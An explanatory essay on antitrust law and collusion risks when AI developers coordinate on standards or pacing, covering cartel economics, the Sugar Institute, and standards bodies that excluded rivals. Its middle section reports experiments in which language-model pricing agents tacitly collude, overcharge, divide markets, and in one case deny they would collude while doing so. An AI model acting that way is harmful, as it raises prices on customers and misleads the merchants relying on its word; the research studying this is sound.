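# Collusion risks when AI developers set standards and coordinate voluntarily

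## What separates a standard from a cartel

Rival companies often agree on technical details such as screw threads or file formats, which helps customers because the products fit together. Sometimes they also agree on prices, and customers pay more. Courts and enforcement agencies use antitrust law (competition law, in Europe) to distinguish useful agreements from harmful ones, and AI developers now have to take it into account too. For example, four frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) might agree on a common test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. They might also agree that none of them will release a new model before 1 June.

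An agreement among four developers to use the same test and an agreement among them to release nothing before June are both horizontal, meaning only that the parties compete in the same market. The same worry may be behind both. But under the first, each developer can still decide what to build, when to sell it and for how much, while under the second, none can sell before June. If one developer would have released a better model in April to get ahead of the others, its customers have to wait two months for it.

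A test that AI developers agree on is a standard. In Circular A-119, which instructs federal agencies on standards, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2016) defines a standard broadly as rules, guidelines or characteristics for products and production methods, in common and repeated use. The definition includes test methods and excludes codes of ethics. An agreed release date is hard to fit under it, because a date describes neither a product nor a way of making one. Agreeing on a date looks more like collusion, which is coordination between competitors that benefits them by weakening competition, at the expense of customers or other outsiders. A cartel is a group of firms that colludes by agreement.

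Firms can also collude without communicating or promising anything, which economists call tacit collusion. If each of the four notices that the others hold back whenever it does, all of them may gradually slow their releases.

A meeting to plan a joint test can turn into one that coordinates release dates, because the participants need to know roughly when each model will be ready. Unannounced release dates, like non-public prices and costs, are competitively sensitive information because they let rivals predict one another's conduct. Sharing them can help developers coordinate as a cartel would, even if nobody proposes a common date.

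### The five attributes of a consensus process

Standards bodies guard against collusion mainly by controlling how standards are made. A voluntary consensus standard is a specification that a body adopts by general agreement, and companies can choose whether to take part and whether to comply. OMB's Circular A-119 directs federal agencies to prefer such standards to ones the government writes for itself, and lists five attributes that the process must have.

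Openness means that interested parties can take part on equal terms and can see how the work proceeds. Balance, which a 2004 statute calls "balance of interests", requires meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties, with no single interest dominating the decisions. Due process requires published procedures, notice of meetings, time to read drafts, access to other people's objections and a fair way of settling disputes. The standards body must also have an appeals process for complaints about procedure. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, so one company cannot block the rest, though the body has to consider its objections fairly.

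The four developers' test falls short of this measure if they write it alone, because the process would be closed to others and represent only one interest. The test would still be a standard in the circular's broad sense, but it would not be a voluntary consensus standard until customers, smaller rivals, outside researchers and others had a real part in developing it.

The difference matters legally. Contreras (2019) describes a lawsuit that NSS, a company that tests security software, brought against AMTSO, an organisation that sets standards for such tests. AMTSO and Symantec, one of its principal members, asked the court to dismiss the most serious claims, arguing that a 2004 statute shields standards bodies from them. The Justice Department objected in June 2019, arguing that the statute protects only bodies whose procedures have five required attributes, and that whether AMTSO's did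 was still an open question of fact. On that reading, a group of sellers does not gain protection just by calling itself a standards body, even if what it standardises is a test.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American rule is Section 1 of the *Sherman Act* of 1890, which outlaws any contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade. A violation is a felony. Corporations face fines of up to $100 million, and individuals face fines of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison.

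Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only where there is an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) cites the Justice Department's manual, which defines an agreement as an understanding or meeting of minds between at least two competitors or potential competitors. It need not be signed, and in a criminal case prosecutors don't have to show that anyone acted on it, because the agreement itself is the offence. A developer that decides on its own to halt a training run because of alarming results has made no agreement. Courts have also declined to treat tacit collusion as a violation, though it may harm customers as much as an explicit agreement would. Felstead cites the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* on this point.

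Read literally, the statute would forbid nearly every business contract, since every contract restrains somebody. Judges have long read it to cover only unreasonable restraints, and they use two methods to identify them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* (2018) describes both.

Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain agreements without inquiring into their effects. The rule applies to restraints that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output", and typically only horizontal agreements qualify. Price fixing is the standard example, and others include dividing up markets and restricting output. Good intentions make no difference. The rule saves courts a great deal of work, but it sometimes condemns an agreement that did no harm.

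Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Suppose a start-up sues over the common test because its model does badly and buyers walk away. The start-up must first prove a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers, and its own lost sales are not enough. It can prove this effect directly, by showing less output, higher prices or worse quality, or indirectly, by showing market power and some evidence that this kind of restraint harms competition. If it succeeds, the burden shifts to the developers to show a procompetitive rationale, such as letting buyers compare models they could not compare before. The start-up can still win by showing that the developers could reasonably have achieved the same benefit by less anticompetitive means, for instance by letting any qualified laboratory run the test.

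Plaintiffs can fail at the first step. American Express had barred shops from steering customers towards cheaper cards, and the government showed that the fees it charged merchants rose. But the government could not show that card transactions as a whole cost more than they would under competition, or that there were fewer of them. Their number had grown by 30% between 2008 and 2013. Four frontier developers could rely on this case only to a limited extent, because American Express's contracts were with shops, not with a competitor such as Visa. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that when competitors have agreed not to compete with each other in some way, it has found harm without first defining the market precisely.

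How strictly courts apply the last step is less settled. In *NCAA v. Alston*, a 2021 case about limits on what American college athletes may receive, the Supreme Court warned against treating the three steps as a "rote checklist". According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2021), the Court added that businesses need not use anything like the least restrictive means. Mondaq's *With NCAA Ruling, Supreme Court Opens the Door to Significant Judicial Oversight* is more pessimistic for standards bodies, arguing that plaintiffs and judges can now design hypothetical alternatives to a body's rules and compare the real ones with them. Both readings can be true. A body has some latitude, but it should be able to explain why it did not choose an obvious, less restrictive rule.

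An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project, and courts judge it along with the project. The clearest cases come from sport. Rival teams must agree on the number of players and the length of a game to have a league to sell, but they do not have to agree on wages. Crowell & Moring's *NCAA v. Alston Signals Peril for the NCAA's Amateurism Defense* notes that courts may now uphold rules like those on team size and game length after a "quick look", a shortened form of the rule of reason.

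A promise to keep the common test's questions out of training data is plainly ancillary, since the test is worthless if a model has seen the answers. A promise to wait for one's own results before launching is probably defensible too. The 1 June date is not defensible, because the test works just as well if one developer launches in April and another in August. A joint project also does not guarantee a short inquiry, or "quick look". In *Alston*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) refused to give the college sports association a quick look because, even if the association was a joint venture, it had monopoly power. Developers who together make up most of a market should expect the same treatment.

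Arguing that a shared delay makes the world safer is a weak defence under the rule of reason. A society of professional engineers defended an ethics rule against competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and it lost in 1978. According to LexPlug's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a brief of the case, the Supreme Court held that the inquiry is confined to whether a restraint promotes or suppresses competition. Congress decides whether competition is good for a given trade. Developers can therefore defend a shared test as something that improves products or helps buyers choose, but they cannot defend a shared delay by saying that competition in AI is too dangerous, even if they are right.

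### Article 101 in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the counterpart of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, and it applies to foreign companies that have customers in the EU. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) explains that it covers even informal agreements, as well as concerted practices, in which firms make no binding deal but "knowingly substitute practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". Some agreements, such as fixing prices, limiting output or paying a competitor to delay a launch, are restrictions "by object", which are so harmful by nature that their effects need not be proven. Other agreements are prohibited only if they restrict competition "by effect", so the authority must examine what they do to the market. Article 101(3) exempts a restrictive agreement if the firms prove four things: it improves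 production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction is indispensable to that benefit, and competition survives for a substantial part of the products concerned. Hua and Belfield liken this test to the rule of reason, but the firms bear the burden of proof on all four points, and restrictions by object seldom pass. They count ethical and safety improvements among the benefits that may outweigh higher prices or lower output, so a safety justification would at least be considered. Firms that violate Article 101 can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

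### Four things developers may agree on

The legal risk of an agreement depends on what the developers agree on. Agreements on technical compatibility, such as a common format for reporting incidents or a common way for models to call outside software, are the least risky. They make it easier for buyers to switch suppliers, and the developers still compete over everything else. These agreements become risky mostly when a committee picks a format to keep a competitor out.

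A common test method is a little riskier. OMB tells agencies that primarily empirical methods of measurement or testing ordinarily warrant less scrutiny than standards with less objective content. This guidance does not bind antitrust courts, but the same reasoning applies because a test yields a number and leaves each company to decide what to do about it. OpenAI and Anthropic did not go as far as a common test in 2025, when each ran its own internal evaluations on the other's public models, as Felstead recounts.

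Adding a pass mark turns the test into a minimum safety requirement. Products that fail either do not reach the market or reach it without the industry's approval, and a small company may be unable to afford compliance when a large one can. A court would probably still apply the rule of reason, but it would have to weigh these effects too. Much depends on how the requirement is written. OMB prefers performance standards, which state the required result and leave the method open, and it tells agencies to consider whether small and medium-sized firms can comply. Developers can still compete over how to meet a requirement that a model refuse to help with weapons, but not if the standard prescribes a particular safety technique that the largest developer owns.

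Limits on pace or output are at the far end. An output restraint is an agreement among competitors to supply less, or to improve products more slowly, than they would if they competed. The 1 June date is an output restraint. A pacing agreement, in which frontier developers jointly commit to slow the growth of AI capabilities, is also one on its face. These developers have debated such agreements since September 2026. Felstead analyzes four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. If each developer pauses independently, the antitrust risk is small. If developers sign a contract to pause, they face a considerable risk of per se condemnation. If a law requires them to pause, complying does not violate antitrust rules.

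In the intermediate version, each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor and promises to stop certain work if its own model or a rival's fails an evaluation. The promise about rivals causes the difficulty, because one firm's failure then restricts another firm's output, much as if the two had agreed on it directly. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective evaluations would give the developers a "colourable" argument for the rule of reason, meaning one plausible enough for a court to take seriously.

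The last two kinds of agreement can overlap, because a safety requirement that no existing model can meet is a pause, even if its drafters call it something else.

All of this is harder to police in a market with few sellers, such as frontier AI. Felstead cites work by RAND, a research organisation, which found that the market for foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run) has some characteristics of a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. A handful of companies can agree on a test within weeks, but they can agree on a release date just as easily.

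Safety cooperation and cartels also share a weakness. Every member gains if all hold back, but each gains more by cheating while the others comply. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) want developers to be able to verify that their competitors follow best practices "rather than cut corners to gain an advantage". This is easier when there are fewer competitors to monitor. But cartels also need to detect cheating, and an audit that reveals which firm skipped a safety test may also reveal which firm is about to launch a product. If there are few enough firms and each can see what the others are doing, they may be able to collude without meeting.

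## What keeps collusion stable in the Sugar Institute and among pricing algorithms

Courts will not enforce a cartel's promises, so a cartel lasts only if each member expects to earn more by keeping its promise than by breaking it. Economists model this choice as a repeated game, in which the same firms compete in the same market period after period and can respond to what the others did before. In the simplest version, whether a cartel can last depends on how many firms there are, how much they value future profits and how long cheating goes unnoticed.

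### The repeated-game condition

Suppose N firms make the same product at the same cost. If they all charge the price a monopolist would choose, they earn a total profit of M in each period, and each gets M/N. A firm that charges a cent less wins all the customers and earns almost M per period until the others discover this, after L periods. From then on, every firm sells at cost and earns no profit.

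Profit next year is worth less than the same profit today. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is what a dollar due next period is worth now. It is low if interest rates are high, and also if the firms suspect that the market will soon disappear. A firm that keeps its promise earns

(M/N)(1 + d + d² + ...) = (M/N) / (1 − d).

A firm that cheats earns M for L periods and then nothing:

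M(1 + d + ... + d^(L−1)) = M(1 − d^L) / (1 − d).

Keeping the promise is at least as profitable when 1/N ≥ 1 − d^L, which rearranges to

d^L ≥ 1 − 1/N.

With four firms, the right-hand side is 0.75. If the others discover cheating after one period, the cartel holds as long as d is at least 0.75. If they need four periods, d⁴ must be at least 0.75, so d must be at least about 0.93. Adding firms also raises the required d, because each firm's share of the cartel's profit shrinks while the reward for cheating stays the same. Fifteen firms need a d of about 0.93 even if they discover cheating after one period.

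These thresholds are easier to meet than they seem if the periods are short. Suppose a period is a month and d is 0.99, equivalent to an interest rate of nearly 13% a year. Four firms could then sustain a cartel even if cheating stayed hidden for 28 months, but fifteen firms could do so only if it stayed hidden for no more than six months.

The condition is the same whatever the firms' reason for holding back. Suppose four developers promise not to train models above a certain size, and each would profit from being the only one to break the promise. If outside evaluators embedded in each company can spot a forbidden training run in one month instead of four, the developers need less patience to keep the promise. An inspector who found secret discounts three months sooner would stabilize a price cartel in the same way.

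The model does assume that the cheat loses everything once the others find out. Suppose instead that it goes on earning a fraction v of M in every later period, perhaps because the customers it won stay with it. The condition becomes

d^L ≥ (1 − 1/N) / (1 − v).

For four firms, v = 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.83. At v = 0.25 it reaches 1, and collusion fails however patient the firms are. This could be a serious problem for developers, because a company that secretly trains a better model keeps it after its rivals object. Verification would then have to catch the training run before it finished.

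### The Sugar Institute, 1927 to 1936

American sugar refiners worked hard to make cheating visible. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sugar Institute, Inc. v. United States* (1936), fifteen companies refined nearly all the imported raw cane sugar processed in the country and supplied 70 to 80% of the refined sugar it consumed. Their products were much alike, so they competed mainly on price and terms of sale. They announced their prices openly, but secret concessions and rebates to customers had become common. In 1927 they founded a trade association, the Sugar Institute, ostensibly to end such unfair practices.

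Under the Sugar Institute's code, each refiner had to publicly announce its prices and terms in advance and stick to them until it announced new ones. The Institute enforced rules of trade to make price cuts easier to detect. Genesove and Mullin point out in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* that it never fixed prices or set production quotas or market shares. Any refiner could still charge less, but it had to tell everyone, and its rivals could match the cut at once.

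The refiners added restrictions on freight charges, brokers, warehousemen and the places from which they distributed sugar. They also prohibited long-term contracts and limited quantity discounts. Most of these rules make sense as ways to prevent hidden price cuts. A refiner could hide a discount by paying a customer's freight bill, or by overpaying a warehouse owner for storage so that he could pass the difference on to a buyer. A long-term contract would let a cheating refiner lock in months of sales before its rivals could respond, which has much the same effect as a larger L.

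The refiners did not behave quite as the model predicts. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) draws on detailed notes of the Institute's weekly meetings. Refiners used the meetings to interpret the rules, to explain actions that others might mistake for cheating, and to settle whether someone had cheated. Some refiners did cheat, and the others retaliated only mildly. A permanent price war over a disputed freight bill would have been expensive, and the meetings let the refiners respond at lower cost.

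The government sued, and in 1934 a federal trial court barred the refiners from 45 practices without dissolving the Institute. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the injunction with some changes in 1936. It condemned the steps the refiners took to ensure that nobody departed from an announced price, but it did not object to announcing prices in advance, which was an old custom in the trade. The Court accepted that competitors may work together to remove abuses, even if prices become steadier as a result, but held that a good purpose cannot justify an unreasonable restraint of trade.

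On this reasoning, four AI developers could each announce a release date and later change it, but agreeing to stick to the announced dates would risk violating antitrust law, even if each had chosen its own date.

The Institute also collected statistics from its members and withheld some of them from sugar buyers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the refiners could not circulate such figures only among themselves if buyers had a legitimate interest in them and could not readily get them elsewhere. Genuinely confidential business information could stay confidential. Sharing statistics was lawful in itself, but not as part of a plan to cut production and raise prices. When AI developers share information about risks, the same questions arise about who receives it and what they use it for.

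Published information can still help competitors coordinate. *Artificial intelligence and the issue of antitrust*, by Liberatore and Mackowski, describes a European Commission case against 14 container shipping lines that regularly announced planned price increases on their websites and in the press. The announcements gave percentages but not the full new prices, so they were of limited use to customers, but the other carriers could still learn from them what each one intended. The case ended when the companies made commitments to address the Commission's concerns. A developer's public statement that it plans to slow down could raise a similar question if the statement is too vague for customers to rely on but clear enough for rivals to follow.

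### Pricing programs that learned by trial and error

Economists have since tested whether software can reach the same result as the refiners without lawyers, meetings or a written code. The best-known early experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and three co-authors. It used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program estimates how profitable each possible price will be in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and updates its estimates with the results.

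In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pricing programs ended up charging more than competing firms would and adopted strategies that resembled rewards and punishments, though nobody had told them to do either. When one program cut its price, the other cut too, and this punishment gradually faded over several periods.

The simulated market is simple enough to check by hand. In the version that Fish and colleagues later used, two firms each pay 1 to make a unit, and if they charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

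q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

If the firms compete for only one period, each charges about 1.47 and earns 22.29. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither firm can gain by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 33.75 from each.

Collusion is fairly easy in this market. The two products are not identical, so a firm that undercuts its rival wins only some of the rival's customers. By the formula above, the best reply to a price of 1.92 is about 1.66, which earns roughly 41 per period until the rival responds. If both firms then went back to competing for good, the condition for collusion would be

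d^L ≥ (41 − 33.75) / (41 − 22.29),

or about 0.39. Two sellers of identical products would need 0.5.

Competition authorities took the result seriously but doubted that it would carry over to real shops. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, quoted by Liberatore and Mackowski, noted in 2021 that the programs needed many rounds of experimentation in a stable market. Few merchants would pay for a long training period full of bad prices. Later research also found that competitors can easily exploit such programs.

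### Language models as pricing agents

Large language models avoid the training problem because their developers have already trained them. Fish and colleagues put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same market for 300 periods. They gave each agent its own costs, sales and profits, and both firms' prices for the last 100 periods. They did not give it the demand formula or tell it that its competitor was a computer. Before setting a price, each agent wrote down plans and insights, which it received back in the next period. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

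Every agent's prompt contained instructions to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. In 21 runs, the prompt also included an instruction not to take actions that undermined profitability. In another 21, it included a statement that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged about 1.69 over the last 50 periods with the undercutting prompt. With the profitability prompt they were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits came close to a monopolist's.

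Fish and colleagues looked for the reason in the agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of those leaned towards avoiding one. This alone proves little, since what a model writes may not affect what it does. So they rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, compared with a monopolist's markup of about 0.92. The substitution also erased the agent's notes on what it had learned, which alone could have raised prices. But substituting sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038, so the content of the plans evidently mattered, though the effect was small.

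In February 2026 they repeated the profitability-prompt runs with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. It still charged more than the competitive price. Prices averaged 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and profits averaged 27.19, a little over 40% of the way from competitive to monopoly profits. In a separate study, the same group found the same tendency to overcharge, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

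Language-model agents may also divide up markets, as cartels do. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) gave agents several products to sell in a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and the total supply determines the price. The agents tended to split the products between them. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, tried a similar set-up with two Gemini-based firms and two products. When the prompt emphasised efficient production, each firm specialised in one product after two rounds. When it emphasised dominating the market and beating the competitor, the firms took five rounds and specialised only partly. An innocent word like "efficient" may therefore encourage market division more than aggressive language does. Each test lasted only ten rounds, so the evidence is weak, but it points in the same direction as the pricing experiments.

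### Prompts and other remedies

The undercutting prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Fish and colleagues then tried a remedy taken from the repeated-game model, in which less patient firms find it harder to collude. They told agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Over 12 runs the average price was 1.685, almost exactly what it had been without the instruction. The agents' plans were 1.8 times as likely to contain concerns about price wars, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future. The result does not refute the model, because the instruction put no number on impatience and even a rather impatient firm has reason to collude in this market.

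A merchant might ask the model whether it will collude. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, it answered that it would not, because fixing prices with competitors is illegal and unethical. Two honest merchants could each get this answer and still end up overcharging their customers.

Jain and Kiran want companies to disclose their pricing prompts and to simulate several wordings before using one. Simulation seems more useful, because a regulator who read the profitability prompt would find nothing wrong with it. But the simulation needs a realistic competitor. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent using the profitability prompt with one using the undercutting prompt, the first charged less than it had against a copy of itself. A company that tests its agent only against copies may therefore misjudge what the agent will charge in the market.

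The agents in the experiments also couldn't collude in the most obvious way, by talking to each other. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run simulated businesses, in which agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. So it is worth barring agents from messaging competitors, even though this would not have changed the results with GPT-4.

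### How far the results carry to real markets

Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many real-world complexities, though they found similar results when demand fluctuated at random and when one firm's product was better. Real markets also have new entrants, changing products, and customers who search for bargains or negotiate. In the study's market, two firms face only each other for 300 periods, which is close to the ideal condition for collusion.

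It is also unclear whether the agents collude in the sense the repeated-game model describes. The paper counts any price above the competitive level as algorithmic collusion if learning algorithms produce it and no human designed it to happen. A cartel in the model also needs a punishment severe enough to make cheating unprofitable. When a rival charged 10 cents less in one period, an agent given the profitability prompt lowered its own next price by about 1 cent on average. If the rival kept its price down, the response would eventually grow to about 2 cents.

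That response would do little to deter a price cut. Suppose both agents charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66. At the measured rate, the other would eventually lower its price by about 5 cents, and the first would still earn about 39 per period instead of 33.75. The agents might react more sharply to a large cut than to the small movements in the data. If they don't, a competitor willing to undercut them could profit substantially. In the mixed pairing, the agent with the undercutting prompt did earn more than its rival, but that doesn't show whether it earned more than it would have with the other prompt.

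High prices hurt customers as much when they come from timid agents as when they come from threats. But timid agents may not keep prices high for as long, because a merchant who notices the chance to undercut rivals can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon. Q-learning programs had a related weakness, which was one of the main reasons to doubt that they would matter in practice.

Evidence from actual businesses is suggestive at best. According to a 2026 study that Fish and colleagues cite, the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and companies that adopted AI pricing saw their markups grow faster. But better pricing software can raise markups without collusion, for instance by finding customers who are willing to pay more. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, so better evidence may come soon.

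### Pooled data in the American rulings on pricing software

American courts have so far dealt with a simpler situation, in which competitors buy pricing software from the same company. Customers of several Atlantic City casino-hotels sued, claiming that the hotels had used software from a vendor called Cendyn to fix room prices. A trial court dismissed the case, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived it on 29 July 2026 in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*. Several trial courts had dismissed similar claims, and the only other appeals court to have considered the issue had upheld a dismissal, according to Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026).

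The trial court and the Third Circuit disagreed about whether the complaint in the Atlantic City case claimed that the software combined the hotels' confidential data (Holland & Knight, 2026). The trial court saw no such claim. The Third Circuit saw one because the complaint described the software as processing each hotel's non-public data "along with" similar data from competitors. The customers also alleged that the hotels followed the software's recommendations at a high rate. Baker McKenzie's *United States Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026) notes that the Third Circuit did not find the software unlawful, settle how it worked or hold that anyone had broken the law.

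In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, the earlier appeals case, which involved the same vendor. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two decisions. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reconciles them by reading both as depending on whether the software pools competitors' non-public information. On this reading, the claim can go ahead if it does, and there is no antitrust case if the software handles each client's data separately. Tools that mix a client's own data with market-wide information fall somewhere in between.

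Pooling also matters economically. A hotel that sees only a competitor's room rate learns about a price cut after it happens. Software that also sees the competitor's bookings may be able to predict the cut, which leaves a hotel that undercuts the others hardly any time to profit. Ordinary cartels can use software this way too. Liberatore and Mackowski mention sellers on Amazon's UK site who agreed not to undercut each other and used repricing software to monitor and adjust their prices.

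If Mayer Brown is right, American law would not cover what the GPT-4 agents did. Each agent used only its own firm's data and its competitor's public prices, and neither firm had agreed to anything. The firms would still have to explain their conduct if investigators asked. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

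European law is broader because Article 101 also covers concerted practices, and Mayer Brown notes that exchanging information can be enough. The Commission's guidelines also hold companies responsible for prices their algorithms set, much as they are for their employees' actions. But Liberatore and Mackowski consider it an open question whether the law covers algorithms that learn by themselves to signal prices and follow a leader.

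For AI developers, whether confidential data is pooled matters more than the software. An evaluator who sees confidential results from several companies and advises each on when to release a model is in much the same position as the hotels' vendor. Keeping each company's data separate would reduce the risk but also make it harder for the evaluator to warn one company about a danger discovered at another.

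### Cooperation that harms outsiders

Researchers who study how AI systems interact have to separate good cooperation from bad without relying on antitrust law, because programs cannot sign agreements or be imprisoned. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to cooperate, conflict when their goals differ, and collude when they cooperate successfully at someone else's expense.

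Cooperation should therefore be judged by its effect on outsiders. Two delivery robots that take turns at a narrow door are cooperating, and so are two pricing agents that avoid a price war, but the pricing agents' cooperation makes shoppers pay higher prices. Making agents better at trusting each other and keeping promises could help with both kinds of cooperation, so a designer cannot assume that a more cooperative agent is safer.

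This test can lead to a different result for AI developers than American antitrust law, under which only effects on competition count. An agreement to delay dangerous models makes customers wait, but it may protect people who never buy from the companies. Both groups are outsiders, and the definition includes no rule for weighing one group's loss against the other's gain.

The comparison between pricing agents and companies has limits because companies can talk to each other. The sugar refiners met every week and could clear up a misunderstanding before it became a price war, whereas the GPT-4 agents had to guess what a price cut meant. Talking can make collusion more stable than the experiments suggest, but it also creates witnesses and documents that prosecutors can use.

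Companies can also sign contracts, and a lawful safety pact can include penalties that a court will enforce, so its members do not have to rely on patience and the threat of retaliation. Members of a cartel cannot enforce their agreement in court, and they risk fines and lawsuits from customers, which make collusion less profitable than the model assumes. The pricing experiments are therefore a better guide to how developers might come to collude without an agreement than to how they would behave after signing one.

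## Standards committees that shut out rivals in boilers, conduit and eSIM

The sugar refiners kept prices up by limiting their own conduct. Companies on a standards committee can get a similar result by writing or interpreting a rule so that a competitor's product fails it. They don't have to discuss prices, and outsiders may see only an ordinary safety requirement. Manufacturers did this to a competitor's boiler part and to plastic conduit, and the US Justice Department suspected mobile operators of doing something similar with eSIMs, the chips that connect phones to their networks.

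### The boiler letter of 1971

A heating boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode. A low-water fuel cutoff prevents this by shutting off the fuel. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when Hydrolevel entered it in the mid-1960s. Hydrolevel's cutoff had a short delay, because surging and bubbling can make the water level seem lower than it is. In early 1971, Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought McDonnell & Miller's cutoffs for years, switched to Hydrolevel's.

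The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with over 90,000 members, wrote the boiler code, which 46 states had adopted. The code required a boiler's fuel cutoff to stop the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. A cutoff with a delay could meet this requirement if the installer mounted it high enough.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, worked for an insurer controlled by ITT, which bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. The two men met with other McDonnell & Miller officials and decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin helped word the question so that the answer would be no, and another McDonnell & Miller vice president sent it.

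An ASME employee routinely passed the question to Hardin, who had helped to write it. As chairman, Hardin could reply without consulting the subcommittee if he treated the reply as unofficial, so he answered it himself. He wrote that a time delay would leave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

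ASME did not require anyone without a stake in an answer to review it. When Hydrolevel demanded a correction in 1972, the complaint went to the same subcommittee, which James now chaired. ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. In 1974, after a newspaper article about Hydrolevel's troubles, ASME investigated and cleared all its officials without discovering that James had helped to write the question. His role became public the next year, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee.

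This may have been part of a pattern. In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive credited the company's success to James's skill in getting code-making bodies to favour its products, and called this "a planned strategy". The executive was arguing that the company should keep James on, so he had a reason to exaggerate, but the company did have more than 70% of the market.

Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything it owned except the lawsuit for salvage value. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost. The court ordered it to pay more than $7 million, but an appeals court found the sum excessive and ordered it recalculated. In 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability, even though ASME had gained nothing, because Hardin had acted with apparent authority, meaning that outsiders could reasonably take his words for ASME's.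 The Court reasoned that if a standards body could escape liability by not knowing what its officials did, it would have an incentive to supervise them as little as possible.

### How a cheap rule can be expensive for a competitor

The letter cost McDonnell & Miller almost nothing and seriously damaged its competitor. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, contrast it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells cheaply until its competitors give up. A large company that cuts prices this way loses money faster than its smaller victims and may never earn it back. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in business. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at practically no cost to the dominant firm.

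Suppose a new standard makes every AI developer, regardless of size, pay for a safety test that costs $6 million a year. An incumbent sells 10 million subscriptions a year and a newcomer sells 200,000. Both charge $200 for a subscription and spend $180 to provide it. The test adds 60 cents to the incumbent's cost per subscription and $30 to the newcomer's. The newcomer's annual profit of $4 million becomes a loss of $2 million, so it will leave the market unless it can grow to 300,000 subscriptions.

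The incumbent's profit falls at first, from $200 million to $194 million. But if it gains the newcomer's customers, it earns another $4 million, and raising its price by 20 cents makes up the remaining $2 million. Any larger increase leaves it better off than before the standard.

In this example the cost is fixed, so it matters because it drives a company out. A rule can also add to the cost of every unit, in which case the smaller firms may stay but sell less. Salop and Scheffman find that such a rule pays for a dominant firm if, at its current output, the price rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose the rule adds c to what it costs the smaller firms to make one more unit. Working through their model, the price rises by

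c / (1 + e / (f(1 − s))),

where s is the dominant firm's market share, e is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises 1%, and f is the percentage by which the smaller firms expand when the price rises 1%. With s = 0.7, e = 1 and f = 2, the price rises by 0.375c. A rule that costs the smaller firms $8 a unit would then pay for the dominant firm as long as it added less than $3 to its own average cost.

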